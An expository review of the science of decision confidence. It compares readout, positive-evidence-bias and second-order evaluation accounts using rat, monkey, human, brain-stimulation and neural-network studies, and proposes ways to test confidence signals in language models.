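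A rat that has waited in vain has growing reason to think it chose wrongly. It should leave once the expected rate of reward from staying falls below what it could earn by moving on:

waiting time = τ ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ) ]

C is the rat's confidence, τ is the 1.5-second constant that sets the typical delay, and k is the average rate of reward from moving on. The odds that the choice was correct are C/(1 − C), so each doubling of the odds, such as a rise in confidence from 80% to 89%, should add τ ln 2, or about one second, to the wait.

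The rats behaved much as the equation predicts. At intermediate difficulties, all ten were more accurate on trials with long waits than on those with short ones. Easier mixtures led to longer waits after correct choices and shorter waits after errors, which is the folded X. This match was a real test of the model because Lak and colleagues had fitted it to the rats' choices and the overall spread of waiting times, without separating correct answers from wrong ones.

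They then used the drug muscimol to silence the orbitofrontal cortex in four rats. The rats sorted odours as accurately as before and waited about as long on average. But they waited less after correct choices and more after errors, so waiting time became a poorer guide to whether they had chosen correctly. In three other rats, who received the drug too far to the side, neither accuracy nor the pattern of waiting changed.

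The experiment shows that a rat can lose much of its ability to act on confidence without getting worse at the task. This result fits both a readout and a separate system that evaluates the decision, because silencing the orbitofrontal cortex would have the same effect whether it computes confidence or receives it from elsewhere. Lak and colleagues think it likely that perceptual areas compute choice and confidence together and pass the result to the orbitofrontal cortex.

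### Monkeys with a sure bet

In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons in the Parietal Cortex*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) looked for confidence in the neurons that take part in the decision. They had two monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, then report the direction with an eye movement after a delay. On half the trials, a third target appeared during the delay. Looking at it brought a guaranteed reward, about 80% of the size of the reward for a correct answer. The monkeys did not know in advance whether they would get this option, so they had to judge the motion every time.

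The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on trials of the same difficulty without the offer. This held even when the experimenters repeated the same pattern of dots, so the monkeys were responding to something that varied inside them as well as to how hard the stimulus looked.

The team recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, which fire faster as evidence accumulates for one direction. Firing rates were high before a choice of the neuron's preferred direction, low before a choice of the opposite direction, and intermediate before a sure bet. The intermediate rates were present even before the third target appeared, and they varied too little from trial to trial to be an average of high and low trials.

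Kiani and Shadlen concluded that the same neurons represent the choice and the certainty behind it, which removes the need for a metacognitive explanation of the monkeys' bets. In their model, certainty depends on the accumulated evidence and how long it took to gather. Time matters because a total that took longer to reach probably came from a weaker stimulus. In a simplified version, where every strength of motion is equally likely and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, evidence v gathered over time t gives a confidence of Φ(v/√t). A total of 2 therefore gives 98% confidence after one unit of time, but only 84% after four. Kiani and Shadlen fitted the model's three parameters to the monkeys' bets and to their accuracy on trials where no bet was offered. The model then predicted 95% of the variation in accuracy on trials where the monkeys turned the bet down.

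Lak and colleagues doubt that such tasks can isolate confidence. A monkey might opt out because its attention or motivation has lapsed, and each trial yields either a choice or an opt-out, but not both. Making the offer late partly addresses this objection, since the monkey has to attend to the motion before it knows that it can opt out. The ambiguity that Fleming saw in opt-out tasks remains, because a monkey could have learnt to take the sure reward whenever these neurons fired at an intermediate rate, as Kiani and Shadlen suggest. On the readout account, a monkey's confidence may be no more than this learned response to firing rates.

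The account is harder to apply when the subject decides when to answer. Many models treat such decisions as a race in which the first total to reach a threshold wins. The winning total is then the same every time, so it cannot show how good the evidence was. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision in the parietal cortex*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) recorded from populations of neurons in the same area during a task of this kind. Shortly before the monkey reported its choice, the neurons that favoured one of the two targets still carried information about whether the choice was correct.

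### Where reliability has to enter

So far the noise has had a fixed size. If it varies, confidence depends on the size of the noise as well as the distance from the boundary. An x of 2 gives 98% confidence when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but only 84% when the standard deviation is 2.

Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris, in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate*, build this into a model called CASANDRE. The choice depends on which side of a criterion the decision variable falls. Confidence depends on the distance between them, divided by the person's estimate of their own uncertainty:

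confidence variable = |V − C| / σ̂

In this model, the person's confidence depends on the distance between the decision variable V and the criterion C, divided by σ̂, their estimate of the standard deviation of V. They report high confidence when the result exceeds a second criterion. The estimate σ̂ is right on average but varies from trial to trial, and this variation is called meta-uncertainty. Suppose the distance is 5 degrees and the true standard deviation is also 5 degrees. On a trial where the person estimates 4 degrees, the result is 1.25, and on a trial where they estimate 6.25 degrees, it is 0.8. If the second criterion is 1, they report high confidence on the first trial but not on the second, even though the evidence is the same.

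The team tested the model on data from 19 people who had sorted tilted patterns into two categories at various contrasts. A version that used distance alone fitted worse for all 19, by a median of 1,179.5 points on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. A difference of ten points usually counts as strong evidence. A version that assumed a perfect estimate of uncertainty also fitted worse for everyone, by a median of 285.2 points.

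In this model, the readout account depends on the uncertainty signal from the previous account. Gain variability in the visual cortex could supply the uncertainty estimate σ̂, and noise in reading it could produce the meta-uncertainty. The confidence ratings can't confirm this, because any other source of an equally noisy estimate would fit them equally well.

### True probability or raw evidence

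Statistical decision confidence is a theory of what an ideal observer would compute. In *Signatures of a Statistical Computation in the Human Sense of Confidence*, Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016) looked for the patterns it predicts in people's confidence reports on perception and knowledge tasks, and argued that a statistical computation underlies the feeling of confidence. The rival view is that people apply cut-offs directly to the raw evidence without computing a probability. If the noise never changes, both views predict the same ranking of answers by confidence, so experimenters have to vary the noise to tell them apart.

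de Gardelle and Mamassian (2015), in *Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments*, did this with clouds of moving dots. In one condition the average direction was close to the boundary and the dots moved in similar directions. In the other, the average was further away but the directions were more scattered. The experimenters adjusted the averages to keep accuracy about equal. Fifteen people did pairs of trials, one of each kind, and said which answer was more likely to be correct.

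Someone reporting true probabilities should have had no preference between equally difficult trials, while someone going by raw distance should have preferred the scattered dots. Some people consistently preferred one kind of trial and some the other, so neither view fits everyone. Their preferences were similar a week later, with a correlation of 0.69. One explanation is that people correct for noise, but some correct too little and others too much.

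Confidence in CASANDRE also differs from the true probability of being correct because it estimates how consistently a person would make the same decision. If someone's criterion is 10 degrees off and their noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees, a pattern halfway between the correct criterion and theirs is two standard deviations from theirs. They would give the same wrong answer 98% of the time and feel sure of it. Plate, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, use this feature to study choices with no correct answer, such as whether to take a smaller sum of money now or a larger one later. Confidence in such a choice is a person's sense of how likely they would be to choose the same way again.

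The folded X can't settle the dispute. In 2018, William Adler and Wei Ji Ma argued that an observer can compute true probabilities without producing the pattern, and can produce it without computing them. The table above illustrates the second point, since it shows the pattern using only raw distances. In their own simulations, Hangya and colleagues also found the pattern in the p-values of an ordinary t-test, which are not probabilities of being correct.

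The first point depends on the task. Suppose patterns in category A usually lean left and those in category B usually lean right, but a few A patterns lean far to the right. An observer with sharp eyesight will see one of these clearly, answer "B" with high confidence and be wrong. Confidence in errors then rises with the tilt, even though the observer's probabilities are correct. Adler and Ma showed that confidence in errors is certain to fall as the tilt grows only if the categories do not overlap or the noise is high. They also found that the 75% average for neutral stimuli appears only if the categories do not overlap and the noise is very low.

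The pattern can also disappear if the observer knows how hard each trial is. Suppose one block of trials contains only strengths of +0.5 and −0.5, and another only +2 and −2. An ideal observer who knows this would be about 65% confident in an error at the average distance in the first block and about 82% confident in the second, so confidence in errors rises with strength. Hangya and colleagues therefore limit their theorem to experiments that mix the difficulties unpredictably.

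The folded X rules out confidence that depends only on how hard a question looks, since that would be the same for correct and wrong answers at each stimulus strength. It does not show that confidence uses only the evidence behind the choice. In *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, Mamassian and de Gardelle (2025) allow for two departures from a pure readout: noise that affects confidence alone, and a "boost" from information that the choice did not use. The two can offset each other, so ratings that look like a pure readout may combine new information with a noisy judgement. Experiments with several levels of confidence or several stimulus strengths can separate the two effects. A pure readout also never puts confidence below 50% on a two-way choice, yet people sometimes know at once that they have made a mistake.

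### The prediction for a language model

The account predicts that a language model's answer logits already are its confidence. On a question with two possible answers, the sign of the difference between their logits determines which answer the model favours, and the size of the difference is the distance from the decision boundary. At a temperature of 1, softmax turns a difference of 1 into a probability of 73% for the favoured answer, and a difference of 2 into 88%. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) propose this difference as the model's decision variable and use the folded X to test the proposal.

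Those percentages need not match how often the model is correct. The same logit difference could go with being correct 90% of the time on arithmetic and 60% on obscure history, unless the network has already adjusted for how reliable its evidence is on each subject. The account does predict that, among equally hard questions, the model will be correct more often when the difference is larger. It also predicts that, once the difference is known, nothing else inside the model will help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

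## The view that confidence counts mainly the evidence for the chosen answer

On the evidence-readout account, adding the same amount of evidence to both answers should leave confidence unchanged, because the difference in evidence stays the same. Experiments on perception have repeatedly found that confidence rises even when accuracy does not. Samaha and Denison (2022) describe this as the positive evidence bias, in which confidence depends too heavily on evidence for the chosen answer (or the correct one, in some versions), while the choice depends on the balance of evidence.

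In 2012, Ariel Zylberberg and others found an early sign of the bias by showing people displays that fluctuated at random and examining which fluctuations came before each choice and confidence rating. According to Rahnev's *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026), choices varied with the evidence for both options, but confidence varied only with the evidence for the chosen option.

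### Equal accuracy and unequal confidence

In *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?*, Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015) used this idea to change confidence without changing accuracy. For 33 milliseconds, they showed 24 students two overlaid striped patterns hidden in visual noise, one leaning left and the other right. The students said which way the stronger pattern leaned and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

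The weaker pattern had either 35% or 70% of the stronger one's contrast. The stronger pattern is harder to pick out when the weaker one is at 70%, so the experimenters raised the stronger pattern's contrast in those displays. They adjusted both kinds of display until each student got about 84% right. Some trials were harder because the patterns were fainter relative to the noise.

Average confidence was 2.42 for the strong pairs and 2.17 for the weak pairs, although average d′ was about the same. Accuracy was less closely matched at each level of difficulty, because the harder versions lowered d′ by 0.77 for weak pairs and by only 0.47 for strong ones.

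A version with moving dots gave a weaker result. Doubling the number of dots, with the same share moving together, raised both confidence and accuracy. When the team left out the five of 19 students whose accuracy had changed most, confidence was only slightly higher with more dots (2.44 against 2.40).

The extra confidence did not help the students act on what they saw. In another task, they had to press a key for one tilt and hold back for the other. They were no better at telling the tilts apart with strong pairs, although they pressed the key more readily.

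According to Rahnev's review, dozens of studies have confirmed the basic effect with many kinds of stimulus. In one of the exceptions, people judged whether a set of patches was redder or bluer overall, and stronger but more varied colours made them less confident at the same accuracy.

### The tuned inhibition model

Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues (2021), in *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*, proposed a circuit that would produce the bias. Their starting point was that sensory neurons differ in how strongly they are subject to divisive normalization, especially by neurons with opposite preferences. The team used the broader term "tuned inhibition" because their hypothesis does not depend on whether the inhibition works by division. Their model, which uses subtraction, has four steps:

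1. Each option i has an accumulator, which adds up the evidence Sᵢ for that option and ignores the other: xᵢ(t) = max(xᵢ(t−1) + Sᵢ + noise, 0).
2. Strongly inhibited units take the difference between the accumulators: δᵢ(t) = max(xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t) + noise, 0).
3. The model chooses an option when its difference unit passes a threshold, which the team set at 1.
4. The accumulators keep running for a fixed delay. The total in the chosen option's accumulator then determines confidence.

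Consider two cases without noise, in which the final totals are 6 against 4 and 16 against 14. The delay here is 50 steps.

| | Weaker evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence per step | 0.06 and 0.04 | 0.16 and 0.14 |
| Totals at the decision (step 50) | 3 and 2 | 8 and 7 |
| Totals at the rating (step 100) | 6 and 4 | 16 and 14 |
| Difference at the rating | 2 | 2 |
| Total for the chosen option | 6 | 16 |

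The two decisions take the same amount of time and, with the same noise added to each, would be about equally accurate. But if the cut-offs between the four confidence ratings are 5, 10 and 15, the first decision gets a 2 and the second a 4. A rating based on the difference would be the same for both.

The delay lets confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The deciding quantity is the same at every decision, as in a race to a threshold, but evidence that arrives later tends to favour the correct answer. The chosen totals are already 3 and 8 when the decision is made, so the delay does not cause the bias. This fits Samaha and Denison's finding, as reported by Rahnev, that processing after the decision does not explain the effect.

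Maniscalco and colleagues suggest that the brain needs both kinds of unit because each is suited to a different task. Strongly inhibited units are good at telling two things apart, since they are less sensitive to random fluctuations, while weakly inhibited units are better at detecting that something is there. Outside the laboratory, things that are easy to detect are usually easy to identify too, so a detection signal would often be a reasonable guide to confidence.

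### Testing the model against behaviour and neurons

The team compared this model with a version that used the difference units for both choice and confidence. The clearest result came from an earlier experiment in which people said which side of a screen contained a faint pattern. Patterns on one side, say the left, always had the same contrast, while those on the right had one of five. As the contrast on the right increased, people became more accurate, but their confidence in "left" answers became a worse guide to whether those answers were correct.

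The chosen-evidence account explains this result. To answer "left" when the pattern on the right is strong, a person must have even stronger misleading evidence for the left. So people make these errors with high confidence, while their confidence in correct "left" answers stays the same. The accumulator version reproduced this result, but the difference version did not.

Both versions could reproduce the confidence gap in Koizumi and colleagues' overlaid patterns, but the difference version needed implausible settings. With the weaker pattern's evidence set at 10% of the stronger one's in the low-contrast condition, the accumulator version needed 25% in the other condition and the difference version needed 89%. Those settings led to different predictions about other measures:

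| Change from weak to strong pairs | Students | Accumulators | Difference units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.25 |
| Faster responses by | 1 ms | 11 ms | 60 ms |

The dot experiment gave a similar result, although there even the accumulator version wrongly predicted that meta-d′ would rise. The comparison is also narrow, because it only favours one readout over another within a single circuit. Unlike CASANDRE, neither version estimates how noisy the evidence is.

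There is much less evidence from single neurons. Maniscalco and colleagues reanalysed recordings from one monkey's superior colliculus, a structure below the cortex that takes part in perceptual decisions. They found preliminary signs that neurons there vary in tuned inhibition, variation that researchers had previously reported only in areas that do not accumulate evidence. This supports an assumption of the model but does not show that weakly inhibited neurons determine confidence. Showing that would require recordings from animals that report confidence in their choices.

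### Neural networks that learn the bias

Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, argue that ignoring the evidence against the chosen answer may be a good strategy for the conditions in which people learn to see, even if the brain has already used that evidence to make the choice. They trained artificial neural networks to classify images and to predict the probability that each classification was correct. The images were handwritten digits or photographs of objects, with varying contrast and noise. The training did not reward the networks for resembling people.

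The team then tested the networks on faint images with little noise and high-contrast images with more noise, with contrast and noise set so that accuracy was equal. The networks were more confident about the high-contrast images. They showed the same bias with two superimposed digits and reproduced the odd result with "left" answers.

Changing the training images changed the bias in the digit networks:

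| What varied during training | Confidence for high-contrast, noisy images |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise | 5 percentage points higher |
| Contrast only | 27 points higher |
| Noise only | Lower |
| Both, in a fixed ratio | No difference |

A network trained on examples that vary only in contrast learns to rely on high contrast, because it strongly predicts a correct answer, whereas low noise is the best predictor when only noise varies. The bias appears because the test pairs high contrast with high noise to keep accuracy equal, so high contrast no longer predicts a correct answer. People may have learnt to rely on contrast in a similar way, from a lifetime of seeing things at different contrasts. Feedback can apparently weaken this reliance, since the odd result with "left" answers nearly disappeared when experimenters told people how accurate their answers and ratings were.

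Webb and colleagues checked whether the networks had learnt a crude shortcut by reducing the training images to two dimensions and calculating the probability of being correct at each point. These probabilities, which represent an ideal observer's confidence, explained 89% of the variation in the networks' confidence across combinations of contrast. Evidence for the chosen answer alone explained 82%, and the balance of evidence explained 42%.

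The networks also used one decision variable for both choice and confidence, contrary to the tuned inhibition model. In the layer before the outputs, one dimension determined the choice. A second dimension predicted confidence, and it was roughly the distance from the midpoint of the first. The bias therefore does not prove that choice and confidence use different signals. But the networks are an incomplete model of the brain. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in rats impaired confidence without impairing choice, and damaging that layer of the networks did not reproduce this effect.

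### More possible answers than the experimenter offers

Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, found another way for the bias to be rational. An experimenter may offer two answers while the observer's brain considers many more. If all the possibilities are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the chosen one follows the softmax formula, with evidence in place of logits and the observer's sensitivity in place of 1/T. Suppose the sensitivity is 1, and the evidence is 2 for the chosen answer and 1 for the other. If these are the only possibilities, confidence is 73%, and it stays there when both values rise by 1. If there are eight further possibilities, each with evidence of 0, confidence starts at 41% and the same increase raises it to 57%. It rises because both offered answers have become more probable relative to the other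 eight, even though the choice between the two is no easier.

The team also retrained Webb and colleagues' networks on sets of two to ten different digits. The bias grew with the number of digits, as the theory predicts. According to the theory, considering extra possibilities also makes confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the two-choice task.

What counts as evidence depends on the question. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) showed people two circles containing dots. A larger total number of dots made people more confident when they had to pick the circle with more dots, but less confident when they had to pick the one with fewer. Kozyra and colleagues argue that observers can switch quickly between sets of possibilities, while a bias learnt from image statistics would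 presumably need retraining to reverse.

### Whether confidence really ignores the other answer

Rahnev accepts the behavioural effect but doubts the usual explanation. Rahnev simulates a task in which people judge which of two circles has more dots, with 100 against 80 in the easier condition and 100 against 99 in the harder one. Accuracy falls from 83% in the easier condition to 52% in the harder one, but confidence based only on the chosen circle is high more often, on 43% of trials rather than 27%. This happens because the chosen circle has the larger of two noisy values, and the larger value tends to be higher with 100 and 99 dots than with 100 and 80. Real people, however, are less confident when the numbers are close.

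A model that counts only the evidence for the chosen answer also predicts that confidence in errors rises as the task gets easier. Many experiments instead find the folded X, in which confidence in errors falls. When Shekhar and Rahnev compared 13 models on three experiments, the chosen-evidence model ranked 12th, 11th and 2nd, and it did well only where confidence in errors rose.

Rahnev's preferred explanation for the bias is that people adjust their confidence too little for noise. Suppose the evidence averages 1 unit on the correct side of the boundary with a standard deviation of 1, and a stronger stimulus doubles both numbers. Accuracy is 84% for both stimuli. Someone who reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 2 units from the boundary will do so on 16% of the weaker trials and 52% of the stronger ones. Shekhar and Rahnev found that the internal evidence spread out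 in this way in three kinds of artificial network that showed the bias. This would explain the bias within the evidence-readout account, without assuming that any evidence against the choice is discarded.

Rational explanations of the bias are also incomplete. Mazor, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2023), in *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*, tested four models of rational observers with noisy evidence. Two reproduced the bias when people told stimuli apart. When people instead judged whether a bright stimulus was present, an unusually dark one beside it made them more confident that it was present, and none of the models explained this. The bias is well established, but the strict claim that confidence ignores evidence for other answers is doubtful.

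### Raising the evidence for every answer in a language model

If a language model's confidence depends on the absolute amount of evidence for its chosen answer, adding equal evidence for every answer should raise its confidence without changing its accuracy. An experimenter could test this by asking the model many questions such as which of two obscure bridges is older, then repeating them with equally persuasive arguments for both bridges. If confidence depends only on the difference in evidence between the two answers, neither confidence nor accuracy should change.

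The experimenter would have to account for other answers the model might give. Arguments for both bridges could make both names more probable and all other answers less probable, which would raise the chosen answer's probability, as in Kozyra and colleagues' example. Comparing only the two names would remove this effect. Any remaining rise in confidence would have to come from a signal outside the softmax probabilities, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves those probabilities unchanged. If Webb and colleagues' explanation also applies to language models, the size and even the direction of the remaining change should depend on which signs of a correct answer were reliable during training.

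## The view that confidence is a second evaluation of the decision

People doing simple timed tasks often notice immediately, without being told, that they have pressed the wrong key. Their confidence in that response is then close to zero. If confidence were purely a readout of the signal that produced the decision, it could not fall below 50% in a two-way choice, because that signal favoured the chosen option.

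The second-order account can explain such cases. Fleming and Daw (2017) compare three models in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* to show what a partly separate evaluation adds.

### Three models of one decision

Suppose a cloud of dots moves either left or right. Rightward motion produces an internal signal that averages +1, leftward motion produces one that averages −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A person who answers "right" whenever the signal is above zero will be correct 84% of the time.

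In the first-order model, confidence depends only on that signal. A signal of +0.5 leads to the answer "right" with 73% confidence.

In the post-decisional model, more evidence arrives after the answer and adds to the first signal. If the new evidence is −1.5, the total is −1, and confidence in "right" drops to 12%.

The second-order model has two signals, one for deciding and one for confidence. Fleming and Daw compare them to two people watching the same dots, where one answers and the other rates the answer. Their signals are correlated because they see the same display, but each person also has noise of their own. The rater knows what the other person answered but not the signal behind it. The proposal is that people judge their own decisions in the same way:

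p(direction | confidence signal, answer) ∝ p(direction | confidence signal) × p(answer | confidence signal, direction)

Suppose the correlation is 0.6. The person answers "left", but their confidence signal is +1, which favours right.

| | Dots moved left | Dots moved right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the confidence signal alone | 12% | 88% |
| Probability of answering "left" in that case | 40% | 11% |
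| Product | 4.8% | 9.3% |

Confidence in "left" is 4.8 / (4.8 + 9.3), or 34%, so the person thinks they have probably made a mistake. The figure is above 12% because the answer is some evidence that the dots moved left. With these settings, confidence would fall below 50% after about 30% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones.

The evaluator is useful only if it is partly independent. If the two signals had the same noise and a correlation of 1, they would be identical, and the model would become the first-order one. The model therefore predicts that people are worse at spotting their own errors when the signals are more closely correlated. Fleming and Daw point out that a rival model of confidence in memory predicts the opposite, so experiments could distinguish between the models.

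They summarize what each model can explain:

| | First-order | Post-decisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence below 50% in one's own choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing changes confidence | No | No | Yes |

### How choosing changes confidence

The last row of the table shows the second-order model's most distinctive prediction. A confidence signal of exactly zero favours neither direction, but the model's confidence is still 69% after either answer. The evaluation takes into account that the decision signal is usually right, so the answer itself counts as evidence. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, simulated people who chose before rating their confidence were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and less confident on average, than those who rated first.

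Siedlecka and others had already tested this with anagrams. Participants judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Their confidence ratings distinguished correct from incorrect decisions better when they decided before rating than when they rated first. Average confidence was also lower when they decided first, but the difference was not statistically significant. In two later experiments, *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found that metacognitive efficiency rose when people had information about their own response, but confidence fell only in the second.

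Interfering with the action can also change confidence. Fleming and Daw describe an experiment in which magnetic pulses stimulated the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, while people judged faint stimuli. Confidence in correct answers fell when the stimulation conflicted with the person's response and rose when it matched, but accuracy stayed the same.

### Brain signals that follow an error

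Electrodes on the scalp pick up a response called the error-related negativity, which peaks about 100 milliseconds after a wrong action and before any feedback. Fleming's review traces it to the posterior medial frontal cortex, near the top of the brain's midline. It can occur even when people are unaware of the error. A later signal, the Pe, is more closely related to awareness. It builds up faster when people detect an error faster, and reaches the same height at the moment of detection regardless of how long detection takes. This is the pattern we would expect if the Pe tracked accumulating evidence that the action was wrong.

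The same signals may underlie ordinary confidence. In 2015, Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung found that the brain activity that distinguished errors from correct responses also predicted how confident people were in their correct choices. *Metacognition in human decision-making* had already argued that common principles may govern confidence and error monitoring.

Recordings from single neurons suggest that error signals are partly general across tasks. Fleming describes a study of neurosurgical patients who did two different tasks. A simple decoder could use the activity of neurons in the posterior medial frontal cortex to identify errors on either task, as well as which task and what kind of conflict had led to the error.

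### Lesions and differences between people

If a separate system evaluates decisions, damage to it should impair confidence judgments but not the decisions themselves. Early evidence came from patients with memory loss. Only those with frontal lobe dysfunction were also poor at predicting whether they would recognize an answer they could not recall, according to Friedemann and colleagues. A later study found that patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, were worse at judging their perceptual decisions but not their memories, though it included only seven such patients.

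In 2010, Fleming and others found that healthy people with more grey matter in the right anterior prefrontal cortex had confidence that better distinguished their correct perceptual decisions from their incorrect ones, after controlling for task performance. This is a correlation, so it does not show that the extra grey matter improves metacognition.

A meta-analysis of 47 brain-imaging studies linked metacognition to a network that includes medial and lateral prefrontal cortex, the insula and the precuneus, a parietal area. Friedemann and colleagues conclude that no single region appears consistently and that researchers have not yet fully replicated the proposed divisions of labour between regions. One proposed division is between predicting future performance and judging past answers. Damage to medial prefrontal cortex impaired prediction in one study, and damage to lateral prefrontal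 cortex impaired judgements of past answers in another.

### A disputed stimulation experiment

Brain stimulation can test causes in healthy people. In 2010, Rounis and others used rapid magnetic pulses to suppress activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. Twenty people saw a square and a diamond for 33 milliseconds, said which was on the left, and rated how clearly they had seen them. The experimenters adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75%. Compared with sham stimulation, real stimulation left people as good at the task but worse at judging their answers, lowering meta-d′ by about 0.4 relative to d′.

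Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, could not replicate this. They asked for confidence instead of clarity, and gave the control group real stimulation at the top of the head. For the first experiment, they recruited 90 people and analysed 53, spread over five groups. The change in meta-d′ relative to d′ was 0.06 higher after prefrontal stimulation than after control stimulation, which is opposite to the effect Rounis and others reported. For the second experiment, they recruited 27 people and analysed 17. None of the 17 both got worse after prefrontal stimulation and stayed the same after control stimulation. Across both experiments, the prefrontal data were about three times as likely if stimulation had no effect as if it had that effect.

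The dispute is largely about which participants to exclude. Bor and colleagues excluded anyone with a hit rate or false alarm rate below 5% or above 95%, for answers or for ratings. Meta-d′ depends on the function z, which becomes very steep near 0% and 100%. Raising a rate from 50% to 54% adds 0.10 to z, but raising it from 95% to 99% adds 0.68, so a few unusual ratings can greatly change the result. The same rule would have excluded 13 of the 20 participants in the original study.

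Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters replied that keeping such people in the analysis did not increase false positives in their simulations, and that Bor's first experiment had a significant result before the exclusions. Bor, Barrett and colleagues answered in *Response to Ruby et al* (2018) that a measure that has broken down should not count, whatever its false positive rate. The significant result came mostly from an unexpected improvement in the control group, and it disappeared with two other ways of estimating meta-d′. The original finding therefore looks fragile, but the prefrontal cortex could still matter, because excluding 13 of 20 people leaves too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

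Results from other stimulation studies differ even in the direction of the effect. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* concludes that the lateral prefrontal cortex does play a causal role. Its experiment used each person's brain scan to aim the pulses, whereas Bor and Rounis both measured five centimetres forward from a spot on the motor cortex. But Bor and colleagues also cite a study in which stimulating either of two prefrontal sites improved metacognition.

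### Strengthening two pathways

Another kind of stimulation is meant to strengthen a connection between areas rather than suppress one area. Di Luzio, Tarasi and colleagues (2022), in *Human perceptual and metacognitive decision-making rely on distinct brain networks*, gave people 90 pairs of magnetic pulses over 15 minutes. The first pulse in each pair stimulated a higher area and the second stimulated early visual cortex, after a delay that matched the time signals take to travel between them. Repeating these pairs should strengthen the pathway.

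The 51 participants judged whether dots moved left or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, before and after stimulation. In one group, stimulation targeted the pathway from V5, an area that responds to motion. In a second group, it targeted the pathway from the intraparietal sulcus, the human counterpart of the area that Kiani and Shadlen recorded in monkeys. The control group received the same pair of pulses as the second group, but simultaneously, which should not strengthen the pathway.

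| Pathway | Coherence needed for 75% accuracy | Change in meta-d′ − d′ |
|---|---|---|
| V5 to early visual cortex | 1.85 points lower | −0.02 |
| Parietal to early visual cortex | No significant change | +0.46 |
| Control | No significant change | +0.02 |

The first pathway changed how well people saw motion, and the second changed how well they judged their answers. The evidence for the second effect is weaker. The difference between groups only just reached significance (p = 0.046), and its Bayes factor was 1.79, compared with 15 for motion sensitivity. A Bayes factor near 1 means the data barely favour either hypothesis.

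A pure readout could explain the first row of the table, because a better signal should improve choices and confidence together and leave the gap between d′ and meta-d′ unchanged. The second row is harder to explain this way, because confidence judgements improved while choices did not. Di Luzio and colleagues suggest that parietal stimulation reduced noise that affects only confidence. This explanation requires some separation between choice and confidence, but not a second source of evidence.

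### Uncertainty in a system and confidence in a person

Fleming argues that the readout and second-order accounts partly describe different things. He calls uncertainty inside the visual system subpersonal because it belongs to a part of the brain, whereas confidence in a decision belongs to the person and is about their own performance. For example, a patient who finds the letters blurry at the optician's concludes that their eyesight is poor, not that the world is blurry.

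Sensory uncertainty seems to contribute to confidence. In 2022, Geurts and others had people estimate the tilt of a pattern while a scanner recorded activity in their visual cortex. The team used this activity to estimate the uncertainty in the cortex's representation of the tilt on each trial. People were less confident when the estimated uncertainty was higher, even when the pattern was the same.

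But people also use a self-model, a set of beliefs about what affects their performance. In one experiment that Fleming reviews, false feedback about how people had scored compared with others changed their later confidence but not their accuracy or speed. Errors in the self-model can therefore cause misplaced confidence even when the evidence is good. Fleming and Daw's model allows for such errors because its evaluator relies on beliefs about how noisy the two signals are and how closely they are correlated. In their simulations, wrong beliefs produced many patterns of over- and underconfidence.

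People may also judge themselves using some of the abilities they use to judge others, as the comparison with two observers suggests. Nicholson and others found that people's explicit confidence ratings became less accurate when they had to think about someone else's mental state at the same time. An equally demanding task of another kind did not have this effect.

Finally, the person has to turn private confidence into a report. When people made decisions in pairs, activity in one medial prefrontal area tracked private confidence, while the lateral frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, also carried information about how to adjust it for a partner. Fleming therefore raises another possible explanation for some of the prefrontal findings. Damage or poor function there might make people use the rating scale inconsistently without impairing their private judgement.

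On this dispute, he argues that a direct readout can be enough in a narrow task, such as opting out of a hard choice. A further stage becomes more likely when evidence arrives after the decision, or when the person has to use or communicate confidence in several ways.

### Whether a single signal could do the same

Critics of the second-order account can explain much of this evidence with one signal. In a model by Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer, evidence keeps accumulating after the answer, and confidence depends on the total at the time of the rating. Maniscalco and Lau proposed that confidence uses a noisier copy of the evidence behind the choice. Their model fitted people's ratings better than models in which evidence for the choice and evidence for confidence developed in parallel. It could also explain why brain damage can impair confidence without impairing choices, since the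 damage might add noise only to the copy.

But extra noise cannot explain reliable error detection. Suppose someone answers "right" because the original signal was above zero, and the noisy copy then comes out below zero. The original signal still favoured right, so an evaluator who takes the answer into account will never put confidence below 50%. If the evaluator ignores the answer, most of the answers they doubt will be correct. To pick out answers that are more often wrong than correct, the evaluator needs new information. The exception is a slip, in which someone gives an answer the original signal did not favour. The evaluator can detect a slip by comparing the answer with that signal.

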